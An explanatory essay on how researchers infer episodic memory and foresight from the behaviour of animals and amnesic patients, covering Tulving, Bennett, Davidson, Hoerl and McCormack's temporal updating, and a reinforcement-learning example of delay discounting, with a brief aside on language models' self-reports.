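# Inferring memory and foresight from behaviour in animals and AI systems

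## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who ask whether animals remember particular past events, or think ahead to particular future ones, have to rely mainly on the animals' behaviour. Suppose a dog buried a bone under a hedge yesterday, and this morning it goes straight to the hedge and digs. It may remember burying the bone as something that happened to it. It may only know that there is a bone under the hedge, much as a person can know where the spare key is without thinking back to the day it was put there. Or it may have no memory of yesterday and no belief about the bone, and dig at the sight of the hedge because digging under hedges has been rewarded before.

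Each of these explanations predicts that the dog will walk to the same hedge. It is similarly unclear why the dog buried the bone yesterday. It may have done so because it pictured wanting the bone later, or because dogs with spare food feel an urge to bury it.

### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

Most of the vocabulary for stating the difference comes from research on people, especially that of the psychologist Endel Tulving, who distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. Tulving later recalled that several speakers on language understanding at a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh used the term "semantic memory", which they had borrowed from an unpublished dissertation. He noticed that they didn't mean the kind of memory psychologists had been testing since the 1880s, and he wanted a name for that kind. He found the phrase "nonepisodic memory" in a philosophy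 book and dropped the prefix to get "episodic memory". He did not claim that the distinction was original, since philosophers and people who studied memory disorders had expressed similar ideas long before.

Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, trace how the two definitions changed. In 1972, Tulving defined episodic memory as the system that stores "information about temporally dated episodes or events" and their relations in time and space. In simpler terms, it is memory for unique events that a person has lived through. He defined semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus", the organised knowledge of words, meanings and rules that a person needs in order to use language. He later widened it to knowledge of the world in general, and accepted that not all of it comes through language. Without that change, the term would be of little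 use for animals. In the 1972 account, semantic memory contains no record of how its contents got there. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but have no idea when they learned it. Similarly, a dog that merely knows where a bone is would have no record of how it learned the location.

In a 1983 book, Tulving grouped episodic and semantic memory together and contrasted both with procedural memory, which covers skills, habits and simple conditioning. Episodic and semantic memories can be true or false, can come to mind consciously, and may take only one experience to acquire. Procedural memory, by contrast, includes the simpler forms of associative learning, in which experience changes the strength of links between stimuli, actions and outcomes. The dog's tendency to dig under hedges would be procedural. If a neighbour's dog has already taken the bone, the belief that it is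 under the hedge is false, but the tendency to dig is not false, only unrewarded this time.

By then Tulving had also come to think that his first definition left out the main thing, the experience of remembering. In a 1985 paper he distinguished "noetic" awareness, which accompanies knowing a fact, from "autonoetic" awareness, the felt re-experiencing of a past event. Autonoetic awareness is also called autonoesis or, more plainly, conscious recollection. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, defined episodic memory as joining a self, autonoetic awareness and a sense of subjective time, and thought it probably unique to humans. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, disputes that episodic memory requires autonoetic awareness.

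The earlier and later definitions require different evidence. The earlier one concerns what a memory is about, and behaviour can provide fairly direct evidence of that, whereas the later one concerns what it is like to have the memory. Many animal researchers therefore use the term "episodic-like memory" for memory that meets behavioural criteria for episodic memory, without making any claim about conscious experience.

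### Facts without events

Studies of brain injury are the main reason to think that knowing and recalling can occur separately. If they always occurred together, evidence for one would be evidence for the other, and the distinction would make little practical difference.

Tulving's group in Toronto spent years studying a man known as K.C., who suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident at age 30. His intelligence and language stayed normal, and he could still play chess and the organ. He knew that his parents owned a summer cottage and that he had spent a lot of time there. He could find it on a map and knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic. But he could not recollect any event from those stays, or from the rest of his life, apart from the last minute or two.

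One objection is that people rehearse facts more often than events, so K.C. may have kept whatever he had rehearsed most. Tulving replied that K.C. knew the difference between stalactites and stalagmites, which he is unlikely to have rehearsed much, yet had lost all memory of an evacuation that kept him from home for days after a train carrying deadly chemicals derailed nearby. Tulving conceded that the objection remained logically possible, and two experiments addressed it more directly by teaching K.C. new material. In one, he studied 64 three-word sentences, such as "reporter sent review", and then had to supply the last word of each. In the other, he learned 96 joking definitions, such as "a servant in name only" for bridesmaid. He learned slowly, but he mastered substantial portions of both sets and retained them normally over weeks and months, even though he could not recollect any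 of his visits to the laboratory.

People who become amnesic in childhood provide further evidence, because they have to acquire most of what they know after the injury. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian, Watkins and colleagues, 1997) describes three people with early damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for remembering events. All three had pronounced amnesia for everyday episodes, but they had attended mainstream schools and their factual knowledge was in the low average to average range. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews findings from a later group of 18 such patients, whose mean intelligence score was a normal 95. Their mean score on a standard memory scale was 61, against 108 for the comparison group.

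One of these patients, Jon, is close to a human version of the dog. He regularly travelled to the researchers' laboratory by underground and took the lift up to the street. One day the lift was out of order and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he confidently reported that he had taken the lift. The researchers asked how he knew, and he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had based his account of that morning entirely on what usually happens. If the lift had been working, the same account would have been correct, and nothing in it would have shown that he wasn't remembering the trip.

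Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025), in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, followed a boy, CJ, whose memory for events was badly impaired after brain tumours and their treatment. When he was 15, they taught him the meanings of 12 abbreviations over three weekly sessions, with his 11-year-old sister as a comparison. Five years later he could still give 9 of the 12, and she could give 3. But he almost never traced the knowledge to the lessons. He said he knew "NCP" (National Car Parks) from going to the car park, and had known it for nine years. His sister remembered the event of learning even when she had lost the fact, and said of abbreviations she had forgotten that she knew they had done them. The study is limited because it had only one comparison child and CJ may have met some of the abbreviations elsewhere in the meantime.

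The division between episodic and semantic memory is not perfectly clean. Amnesic patients usually learn new facts more slowly than other people do. In one experiment, Jon could recall only half of a set of new facts after six rounds of teaching, while the comparison group could recall them reliably after three. Adults whose hippocampus is damaged late in life often have trouble with new facts as well as new events. Some psychologists suspect that a small remnant of episodic memory explains what the patients manage to learn, and others doubt that there are two systems at all. The hippocampus's role in semantic memory is still controversial, according to *Hippocampal contributions to semantic memory retrieval*, and recent accounts such as *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* place more emphasis on how the two kinds of memory interact.

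The argument about animals needs this work to establish only that someone can learn something on a particular occasion and act on it years later without being able to recall the occasion. This holds even if recalling and knowing rely on many of the same mechanisms. Experience can also affect later behaviour without producing knowledge. Amnesic patients identify a word more easily if they have just seen it, although they may not remember seeing it.

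### Foresight, and behaviour that only serves the future

K.C. could not remember events from his own past, and when asked, he also could not say what he would do later that day, the next day or at any time in the rest of his life. Cases like his encourage the idea that remembering and looking ahead are linked. Suddendorf and Corballis (1997), in *Mental time travel and the evolution of the human mind*, treat them as one ability, mental time travel, which includes reconstructing personal events from the past and constructing possible events in the future.

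Foresight here means representing a particular future situation and acting now because of it. Behaviour can serve the future without foresight. A squirrel that stores nuts in autumn can eat them in winter, but even a young squirrel that has never lived through a winter stores food. Thomas Suddendorf and his co-authors make this point in a book reviewed in Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022). They attribute the behaviour to instinct because the young squirrel has no experience from which to form an idea of winter. This argument doesn't cover older squirrels, which might have the same instinct and also expect the cold. Their behaviour would look the same to an observer either way.

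Instinct can prepare an animal for events far in the future. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, a field study that argues for planning in apes, acknowledges that innate rules for responding to environmental cues may be enough even for long-distance migration, and that associative learning may often work as well as planning. According to *Ants Can Anticipate the Following Quantity in an Arithmetic Sequence*, hormones and changes in the environment control many seasonal behaviours, which require neither learning nor any sense of the future.

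Showing that an animal benefits from its past experience does not help either. Suddendorf and Corballis observe in *The evolution of foresight* that any form of memory, from a conditioned reflex to a vivid recollection, can be an advantage only through what it contributes to future survival. In their view, kinds of memory differ in how flexibly an animal can use them to prepare for the future, and episodic memory is the most flexible. Researchers have therefore looked for preparation that instinct and habit would not produce. *Time in mind* describes one well-known criterion, which is that the animal acts for a need it does not have at the time.

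### What speech adds

Memory is easier to study in humans because people can describe what they experience. In a standard memory test, a person studies a list of words and later picks them out from among others. Tulving explains that a correct answer may come from someone who recalls the moment the word appeared, someone who knows the word was on the list but does not recall seeing it, or someone with no awareness of having met it before. For a long time experimenters assumed that every correct answer was of the first kind. Because the answer is the same in all three cases, they now ask people whether they remember the word or just know it.

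Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, imagines asking a rat why it is about to press a lever, the day after it learned to press it for food. The rat might answer that a pellet would appear, yet have no memory of ever having pressed the lever. Researchers can only observe a real rat pressing the lever, because they can't ask it why.

Speech can mislead too. Jon was sure about the lift, and CJ gave one plausible but false account after another of how he knew things. CJ could sometimes answer questions about recent events correctly, but he would remark that he had just "worked it out". In both cases, a further question and an independent record of what had happened revealed the gap between what they said and what they remembered. An investigator can keep questioning a person and compare the answers with the facts, but an experimenter working with animals has to arrange a situation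 in which the different explanations would lead to different behaviour, which is much harder.

### One behaviour, several causes

One pattern of behaviour can have several possible inner causes. If recalling, knowing and habit all make it equally likely that the dog will dig under the hedge, then seeing it dig, however often, does not change their relative odds. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, use the name "Problem of Alternatives" for the question of what besides episodic memory might explain the evidence, and how to judge between the explanations. In one of their examples, chimpanzees and bonobos take more interest in photographs of apes they once knew than in photographs of strangers, even after 25 years apart. The apes may be recalling times they spent together, or the faces may just look familiar.

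Changing the situation can help separate these explanations. Suppose the dog watches its owner dig up the bone and carry it indoors. A dog that only has a habit of digging under hedges should go there anyway, while a dog that knows where its bone is should not. If the dog stays away, the simple habit looks less likely, though a more elaborate account of associative learning might still explain the behaviour. But a dog that recalls burying the bone and seeing it removed would stay away too. Knowing and recalling are harder to separate from each other than either is from habit, and much of the research on animal memory is an attempt to separate them. The explanations also need not exclude one another. Tulving held that few if any memory tasks depend on a single system, and a dog might dig partly from habit and partly from knowledge.

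The answer matters morally. Dread needs some idea of what is coming, and regret and some forms of grief seem to need the ability to revisit the past. Boyle and Brown suggest that episodic memory may affect whether an animal can go on suffering from an old injury through something like a traumatic flashback, or go on taking pleasure in a good day. An animal without episodic memory would not necessarily suffer less. It would be spared the dread of tomorrow's visit to the vet, but during the visit it could not take comfort in remembering that the last one ended. Death is the hardest case. Some philosophers tie the harm of dying to the long-term projects and the sense of oneself over time that death cuts off. If those depend on episodic memory, a painless death might not harm a creature that lacks it. Boyle and Brown claim only that this might be so, and a straightforward reply is that death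 also takes away whatever good life the animal would have had, whether or not it could look forward to it.

The same problem arises for AI systems. When a language model ends a line of verse with a good rhyme, it may have chosen the rhyme in advance or only on reaching the last word, and the line looks the same either way. Researchers can examine and alter a model's internals far more freely than an animal's brain, but the model's statements about its own memory and plans are hard to rely on because it learned to talk about such things from human text.

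## Can behaviour without language show a belief about the past?

Anyone who tests animal memory assumes that some behaviour could show that an animal is thinking about the past. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in his 1964 book *Rationality* that only the use of language could show this. His claim covers other beliefs about the past as well as episodic memory. K.C., for example, believed that he had stayed at his parents' cottage, though he could not recollect any of his stays. If Bennett was right, a dog can't have even a belief of this kind.

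### Bennett's argument

In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett (1988) conjectured that many animals have beliefs and wants, and asked which beliefs their behaviour could show.

His argument starts from how people attribute beliefs to any creature. They watch what it does and ask whether the act suits the situation, given what the creature presumably wants. If a dog wants a bone and digs where there is one, that is some reason to think it believes there is a bone there. The digging is evidence of this belief because it suits what the belief is about, the presence of a bone in that spot.

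The dog's digging succeeds only if there is a bone under the hedge now. It fails if the dog buried a bone there yesterday but a fox took it overnight, and it succeeds if the dog buried nothing but a child pushed a bone under the hedge this morning. What happened yesterday matters only if it affects what is there now. Bennett thought this holds for everything an animal does without language. On his view, an animal's acts suit particular things in its present surroundings, so they can show only beliefs about those things.

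Unlike other behaviour, a sentence can be specifically about the past or about a general truth. "I buried a bone here yesterday" is true or false because of what happened yesterday, whatever is under the hedge now, and "Foxes steal bones" is not about any one fox. Bennett therefore concluded that only a creature that can say such things can show that it has beliefs of either kind.

In 1988 he restated the point with a dog that hides from a man because he looks like someone who kicked it the day before. The kick affects the dog's behaviour and even its beliefs, since it now takes this man to be dangerous. But the dog need not think that someone like this kicked it yesterday. It may also hide from everyone who resembles a past attacker without thinking that all such people are dangerous. The dog would need something like a past tense to express the thought about yesterday, and something like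 the word "all" to express the general thought.

Having some language is therefore not enough. Bennett imagined a creature, the Describer, that quickly and accurately describes whatever is in front of it and can't talk about anything else. He thought it was more like an elaborate thermometer than a person. He later saw a resemblance between the Describer and the chimpanzees that the psychologist David Premack and his colleagues taught to make sentences out of coloured plaques. The chimpanzees' statements always described their immediate surroundings, and their commands always called for immediate action.

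*Preface of second edition of Rationality* (Bennett, 1986) summarises two further conclusions that Bennett drew. He inferred that creatures without language, which cannot show beliefs about the past or general beliefs, cannot have them either. He also argued that each kind of belief requires the other.

### The honeybees

Bennett reached these conclusions by thinking about imaginary honeybees. As Dennett explains in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Bennett started with behaviour that plainly wasn't rational and asked what he would have to add to make it so, whereas philosophers usually started with human speech and asked which of its features made it rational. Bennett used "rationality" to mean whatever sets the human intellect sharply apart from that of every other known species.

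A honeybee that has found food dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance to the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun as seen from the hive. An observer can state the rules of this code, but Bennett denied that the bees have rules, because a creature that has a rule must be able to break it. He did not deny that bees have minds, and *On Being Simple Minded* points out that he expressed no clear opinion on whether they have beliefs and desires.

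Bennett first added denial, imagining a movement that a bee makes if and only if it has just watched another bee dance, or fly off after a dance, in a way it knows is against the rules. Such a bee responds to the rule itself, whereas a real bee's dancing merely conforms to it. Bennett then gave the bees dances about danger as well as food, and different dances for the past and the future. The dances have reusable parts, so all dances about food share one feature and all dances about the future share another. A bee that knows the parts can combine them to report that there was food in one place and will be danger in another.

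The past-tense dances matter most here. A bee that follows an ordinary dance and finds no food has learned that the dance was wrong. If the dance was about last week, an empty flower bed today doesn't show that it was wrong, so to deny the report, a bee has to go by how things were then. Its denial fits a past state of affairs in a way that the dog's digging does not.

Bennett wrote that if the bees accepted every denial, "a single irresponsible bee" could destroy the whole community's reasons for believing anything in one afternoon. The bees must therefore be able to challenge denials, which means giving reasons and objecting to bad ones. To recognise a bad reason, a bee must understand to some degree that a form of argument is good or bad whenever anyone uses it, and so must have begun to think in general terms.

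The need for reasons may also explain why Bennett thought that beliefs about the past and general beliefs depend on each other. Nobody can go back to last week to check a report of food there. A bee could point to a present trace, but the trace is evidence only if such traces generally come from food. Evidence for that generalisation consists largely of past cases. The argument is more convincing about defending beliefs than about having them, because a person can remember seeing a fox last night without relying on any view about foxes in general.

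Bennett's confidence in the argument varied. He criticised and retracted it in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), then wrote in the 1986 preface that the retraction had been too hasty and that the argument still seemed worth considering. In 1988 he called it a "hunch" that only language can show thoughts about anything beyond the present and particular, and said the question was open.

### Beliefs that behaviour cannot show

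Even if only language can show a belief about the past, it does not obviously follow that a dog has no such beliefs. A dog lying on a rug might recall burying its bone and do nothing about it. Bennett asked whether he had merely found a fact about how such thoughts can be shown, and didn't think so. But he admitted that he did not know how having a kind of thought is connected to being able to express it.

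Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes two views of belief. On the first, a belief is an inner state and behaviour is only evidence for it, so a creature could have a belief without any means of showing it. On the second, having beliefs simply is behaving in certain complicated patterns, so a creature that could not produce the pattern could not have the belief. To test the second view, Bennett imagines an animal whose brain contains thousands of separate mechanisms, each producing one response to one input. The animal behaves exactly as if it had a certain belief, though nothing in its brain corresponds to that belief. He is sometimes strongly inclined to say that it has the belief anyway, but he leaves the matter unsettled. His inference that a creature cannot have a belief it cannot show is only as strong as the case for the second view.

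A more cautious conclusion does not need that view. Bennett compares two accounts of an animal that can count to three. In the first, the animal has no concept of four. In the second, it has the concept, but something prevents the animal from using it except to compare one group of four with another group. If both accounts predict the same behaviour, the second needs further support because it adds a concept and an obstacle. Likewise, anyone who says that dogs have memories of yesterday that can never affect what they do needs a reason for adding both the memories and whatever stops them from having any effect.

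A reason to attribute a belief about the past to an animal might come from a wider theory of how its mind works, or from its brain. Bennett allowed that we can use brain data to infer a creature's state of mind, provided we have first used behaviour to link the brain state to the mental one. In humans that behaviour includes speech, so we might use a link found in people to interpret brain data from an animal that can't speak.

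The philosopher Donald Davidson went much further than Bennett and argued that creatures without language have no beliefs. He discussed an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog misses this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we would say, almost certainly correctly, that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. "Went" is in the past tense, but the barking fits a belief about where the cat is now, so Bennett could accept the example by changing "went up the oak" to "is up the oak".

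Davidson rejected the claim that a dog could believe that a cat had gone up an oak. The oak was also the oldest tree in sight, and he asked whether the dog believed that the cat had gone up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe one without the other, but he found it hard to make sense of the question for a dog. He also thought that nobody can believe something to be a tree without many general beliefs about trees. He conceded that these points suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. To rule out such thought entirely, he argued that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language.

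Few of Davidson's critics accept the last argument. Roskies considers several meanings of "concept of belief" and finds the argument unsound on each, since the premises are all true only if the meaning shifts between them, and then the conclusion does not follow. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* also finds the argument unconvincing, though it takes more from Davidson's other points and defends a middle position on which animals can have simple thoughts. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, see little reason to think that belief requires language.

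Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as making a weaker claim, that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. On either reading, Davidson's argument is little help with memory. It casts as much doubt on the dog's belief about where the bone is now as on any belief about yesterday, so it cannot distinguish knowing from recalling.

### Could a pattern of behaviour require the past?

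Bennett's other main premise is that acts without language always suit what is present and particular. In the 1986 preface, he gave a way to test this premise. He wrote that whether behaviour justifies crediting an animal with a concept depends partly on whether an observer needs that concept to pick out the situations in which the behaviour occurs.

The 1991 paper develops this with an animal that gives a particular cry. If it cries whenever a dark patch appears in a clear sky, a link between one stimulus and one response explains the behaviour without mentioning predators. But suppose it also cries in response to dozens of other sights, sounds and smells that have no sensory feature in common. An observer could add a separate link for each, but if all the situations share is that they give the animal evidence of a predator nearby, it is simpler to say that the animal cries when it thinks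 there is a predator nearby.

Most effects of past events don't meet this standard. An observer can say which men the kicked dog will hide from by describing their appearance, without mentioning the kick, even though the kick explains how the dog came to avoid them. Similarly, if a dog digs under the hedge, growls at other dogs that come near it and refuses to be led away, the belief that there is a bone there now is enough to explain all three behaviours.

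Food that spoils is a harder case for Bennett. Imagine a dog that buries meat and bones in many places on different days. It digs up yesterday's meat, ignores last week's and digs up bones of any age, although it can't see or smell any difference at the surface. To predict where it will dig, an observer has to mention when it buried each piece of meat. The scrub jay experiments rely on food that spoils in much the same way. A defender of Bennett could reply that the dog merely believes that this meat is good now and that meat is bad, perhaps because some trace in its memory weakens over the days. The burial would then be part of the belief's history, like the kick, rather than part of what the dog believes.

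This reply is harder to defend if the dog can use what it learns after burying its food. Suppose it learns, from meat it did not bury, that meat spoils in three days, not ten, and it immediately stops visiting its own stores that are more than three days old. It could not pick out those stores if it had only classed each one as "good" or "bad". It needs something that varies with the time since each burial, and it has to combine that with the new information about meat. If it did this with many foods and many kinds of new information, the simplest description might well be that it keeps track of when it buried things and works out from that which stores to visit. By Bennett's criterion, it would then count as having a belief about the past, and probably a general belief about meat as well.

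The example counts against the premise even if no actual dog does this, because the premise is that no such pattern is possible. Bennett could answer that the dog believes only that the meat is five days old, which is a fact about the meat as it is now. But the meat is five days old because of something that happened five days ago, so it is hard to say whether the belief is about the present or the past. The argument depends on a sharper distinction between the two than there seems to be.

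The dog's success would also not show that it remembers burying anything. It could know the age of each store as a fact, the way people know the date of a battle.

### Dennett's intermediate cases

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who admired the book and came to similar views about attributing beliefs, makes a related complaint. Bennett held that bees either have reasons for dancing or do not, and that since they do not, their dances aren't a language. Dennett thinks this leaves out everything in between. He distinguishes doing something for a reason from having a reason for doing it. Shivering helps an animal keep warm, so there is a reason for it, but the animal doesn't normally have that reason in mind. Some gazelles leap high in the air when a predator chases them. This shows that they are strong and hard to catch, so predators tend to leave them alone, though neither animal needs to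 understand why. Natural selection has favoured the behaviour because of what it achieves.

Dennett needs such cases to explain how reasoning could have developed gradually, in evolution and in a single life. Young children say thousands of things before they give clear evidence of having reasons for saying them, and on Bennett's strict view this early speech would not be communication.

Dennett's objection is about reasons, but it extends to memory. A creature might store the time and place of a few kinds of event and use them for a few purposes, without being able to think about the past in general. Its memory would be more than a mere change left by past events, but much less than that of a person telling a story about last summer. Dennett's distinction can also support sceptics, because an animal could behave just as it would if it remembered, without remembering anything, much as the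 young squirrel stores nuts without knowing about winter.

### The dog and the day after tomorrow

Bennett was less strict about the future than about the past, and allowed that the thoughts Premack's chimpanzees expressed might concern the future. Some years earlier, in *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised a doubt about whether animals can have such thoughts. He remarks that we say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow, and he asks why not. Later he grants that a dog can believe its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. He asks what the dog cannot do here, and does not give a direct answer.

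Wittgenstein could imagine an animal angry, frightened, happy or startled, and he offered a cat stalking a bird as the natural expression of an intention, so he was not sceptical about animal minds in general. He was more guarded than Bennett about memory. He answered "of course" to the question of whether a person who has learned no language is unable to have certain memories, but he meant verbal memories.

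Wittgenstein thought that only those who have mastered a language can hope. He compared the concept of hope to one that describes someone's handwriting, which does not apply to beings that do not write. On this account, a dog lacks hopes rather than hiding them from us, because hope belongs to a complicated way of living that dogs do not share.

*Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes, suggests reading Davidson's argument as an explanation and defence of Wittgenstein's remark about the beating. But the argument would prove more than the remark requires, since it would also imply that the dog cannot believe its master is at the door.

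Bennett's criterion better explains why "tomorrow" sounds wrong. A frightened dog cowers in much the same way whether the beating is due tonight, tomorrow or next week, so an observer never needs the date to describe what it does. But if a dog hid its master's stick only on the evening before a beating, and was otherwise calm, we would have some reason to say that it expected the beating tomorrow. An experimenter would still have to check that nothing else about those evenings, such as the master's mood, had come to trigger the hiding by itself.

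## Keeping track of the world without remembering the past

A dog that believes there is a bone under the hedge can dig it up without thinking about yesterday. In *Thinking in and about time*, Hoerl and McCormack (2018) argue that all animal memory works like this. They think animals and human infants keep track of how the world is now but cannot think about how it was or will be. They call this tracking temporal updating and contrast it with temporal reasoning, which lets people think about events at other times and seems to develop in children at around four or five.

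On Hoerl and McCormack's view, animals lack not just episodic memory but even beliefs about the past like K.C.'s belief that he had stayed at the cottage. Boyle and Brown list Hoerl and McCormack among the researchers who hold that animals have no memory of past events at all.

### How updating works

An animal that only updates has a model of its surroundings, rather like a map. The model can include things the animal can't currently perceive, such as a buried bone. When the animal learns that something has changed, it alters the relevant entry and keeps no record of the old one. If a dog sees a fox carry off the bone, "no bone under the hedge" replaces "bone under the hedge", and nothing in the model represents that a bone used to be there.

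A single experience can change a model of the world, and the change can last a long time even while it is of no use. An animal that learns something from one experience and acts on it weeks later may therefore only have updated its model, without remembering the experience.

The model can also change over time. Suppose a timer starts when an animal stores some food, and after a certain interval the timer changes the model's entry from "fresh food here" to "stale food here". The animal's behaviour then depends on how long ago it stored the food, although it never represents when that was. This differs from ordinary forgetting because the interval depends on what the animal has learned about how long the food lasts.

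A timer that runs for five days could work by counting days and nights, although most laboratory research on interval timing in animals covers periods of less than a day. An animal that remembered storing the food would also need some way to tell how long ago that was.

Temporal reasoning requires a model that represents other times as well as other locations. A creature with such a model can represent an event as happening at a particular time that won't recur, as coming before another event, and as past, present or future. An animal with only a daily rhythm might turn up at a feeder every noon without distinguishing today's noon from yesterday's.

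In *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, a reply to their critics, Hoerl and McCormack (2019) compare two explanations of why a dog digs where it buried a bone yesterday. If the dog digs because it believes that it buried a bone there, it must also believe something like "buried bones stay put", or it would have no reason to think the bone is still there. They take this point from Bennett. On the updating explanation, the dog needs only one belief, that there is a bone there, which it acquired yesterday and still has.

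### A bird with two caches

The scrub jay experiments are the best-known evidence that animals remember when things happened, and a simplified version shows how updating could produce the same behaviour. A bird hides worms at site A and peanuts at site B. It prefers fresh worms to peanuts, but has learned that worms are still good after 4 hours and rotten after 124, while peanuts keep.

| Time | What an updating bird stores | What a temporally reasoning bird stores | Where both search first |
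|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | "Fresh worms at A, peanuts at B." A timer for the worms starts. | "I am now hiding worms at A and peanuts at B." | No search yet |
| Hour 4 | "Fresh worms at A, peanuts at B." The timer is still running. | "I hid worms at A and peanuts at B 4 hours ago." The bird knows that worms last this long, and infers that those at A are fresh. | A |
| Hour 124 | "Rotten worms at A, peanuts at B." The timer has changed the entry for A. | "I hid worms at A and peanuts at B 124 hours ago." The bird knows that worms don't last this long, and infers that those at A are rotten. | B |

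The two birds behave alike because they have the same belief about site A when they choose where to search. The second bird reaches that belief by combining a memory of hiding the worms with an estimate of the time since then and a general fact about worms. Hoerl and McCormack use this to answer the charge that they have invented a special explanation for each experiment. Any account of the bird's choice has to include a belief about what is at A now, and they add only the timer. That makes updating the simpler explanation, though it doesn't show that updating is the true one.

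They explain apparent foresight in a similar way. A raven that picks up a tool may want the food in a box that it believes is somewhere nearby, without picturing a later time when it will open the box. A jay that stores peanuts in a tray where it will later want them may simply have learned that this tray is a good place for peanuts.

### What updating could not produce

Updating gives the right answer only if the animal learns about changes in the order they happen. Suppose the dog's owner sometimes buries a bone under the hedge, and a fox sometimes digs one up. Last night the fox came first and the owner second, so there is a bone there now. A dog that watched both visits would know this, because it would update its model after each one. But suppose the dog slept through both, and in the morning finds signs of the owner's visit before signs of the fox's. If it simply updates its model after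 each discovery, it will add a bone and then remove it, and wrongly believe there is no bone there. To get this right, the dog must work out that the fox came before the owner.

Hoerl and McCormack had already given children a problem of this kind. They used a box with a window that held one object at a time. One button put a marble in the window, another put a toy car there, and each new object replaced the last. The children also learned that one of two dolls always went first. The experimenters then covered the window. When the children watched the dolls press the buttons in turn, even three-year-olds could say what was in the box. In a second version, the dolls pressed the buttons behind a screen, and the children then saw each doll beside the button it had pressed. To answer, they had to work out from the dolls' order which button had been pressed last, and even four-year-olds struggled.

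Planning can require this too. Martin-Ordas showed children two rooms, one with a locked box of marbles and the other with a marble run, and asked them to choose an object to take back to the rooms. Three- and four-year-olds correctly chose the key to the box, but only five-year-olds could say which room they should go to first. Children can choose the key using only a belief about what it opens, but to choose the room they have to think about the order of two future events.

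Hoerl and McCormack thought that researchers could adapt both kinds of task for animals, though nobody had done so when they wrote. In an animal version of the box task, if the animal had often seen that the second actor's button matched the contents, it could learn to rely on that actor and ignore the order. So the experimenter would have to teach the order and the effects of the buttons separately, and give most weight to the first trial that combined them.

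### Timers and rates

The journal published the article with 33 commentaries. Povinelli, Glorioso, Kuznar and colleagues (2019) agreed that there is no evidence of temporal reasoning in animals, but many other commentators disagreed. In *No doing without time*, Pan and Carruthers (2019) ask how the timer is supposed to work. Hummingbirds can learn how quickly different types of flower refill with nectar and time their visits accordingly. Suppose a bird drains a flower, finds it full 20 ticks of its internal clock later, and drains it again. It returns after another 10 ticks and finds the flower almost empty. If the bird can represent time, it can store the fact that the flower takes between 10 and 20 ticks to refill. Pan and Carruthers do not see how it could otherwise learn to come back after 20 ticks and not after 10.

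Hoerl and McCormack answer that some states of the timer become associated with "this flower is empty" and others with "this flower is full". When the timer reaches a state associated with "full", the bird represents the flower as full. How the timer comes to match the flower is a separate question. The bird must need repeated visits after different intervals, but so would a bird that represented elapsed time.

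This answer is fair, but it makes the timer more like a memory of when something happened. The imagined dog buries its meat before learning how quickly meat spoils, so it would need a separate timer for each store and an adjustable link between the timer's state and whether the meat is good. Hoerl and McCormack can still say that the timer controls what is in the dog's model without being part of the model. But that distinction affects behaviour only if there is something the dog can't do with its timers, such as compare two of them to work out which store it made first.

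Pan and Carruthers also point out that foraging animals seem to compare the rate at which they are finding food with the average rate elsewhere, and a rate is an amount per unit of time. Hoerl and McCormack compare this to a car's speedometer. A driver who sees the needle above the limit can slow down without thinking about where the car was a moment ago. Similarly, an animal could respond to a single internal quantity that rises and falls with the rate of reward.

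### Choices that depend on delay

Osvath and Kabadayi, who ran the raven experiments, object that Hoerl and McCormack ignore the effect of delay. The ravens could take a small piece of food immediately or choose a tool that would get them better food. They took the small piece more often when they had to wait 15 minutes to use the tool than when they could use it straight away. Osvath and Kabadayi conclude that the length of the wait influenced the ravens' choice.

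Hoerl and McCormack reply that in the condition without a wait, the birds had just walked past the box and seen it, so the box was closer in space as well as time. But they don't rely on this point, because many other studies suggest that animals are sensitive to delay. Their main reply is that a raven can find out about a delay only by experiencing it, and that the experience may simply lead it to value the tool less.

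Brown (2023), in *Inter‐temporal rationality without temporal representation*, gives this kind of reply a more general basis. On a common view, being rational over time means maximising total expected discounted utility. If r₀ is the reward from the next action, r₁ the reward from the one after, and so on, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Brown analyses reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards which actions to take, and argues that an agent could meet this standard without representing durations or which events come before which.

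For example, suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. One opens onto food worth 8. The other leads through two empty rooms to food worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Each time the agent moves through a room, it adjusts the room's stored value towards the reward it has just received plus 0.9 times the value of the next room. After enough visits, the second room has a value of 10, the first room 9, and the door to them 8.1. Since 8.1 is more than 8, the agent takes the longer route. With a third empty room, the value of that door would fall to 7.29, and the agent would take the nearer food. The agent balances the size of each reward against the delay, even though it stores only one number for each option and nothing about when the food will come.

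The ravens could have made their choices in much the same way, and in many cases so could people. Someone who stops drinking early on a work night may be picturing the next morning, or past hangovers may have made a third drink less appealing. Brown's conclusion is about what is possible for an agent, and doesn't settle how people make such decisions. Some human behaviour also doesn't fit this pattern. A person told that a payment will come in three weeks instead of three days can take this into account immediately, without having experienced either wait.

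### Sequences and memories of events

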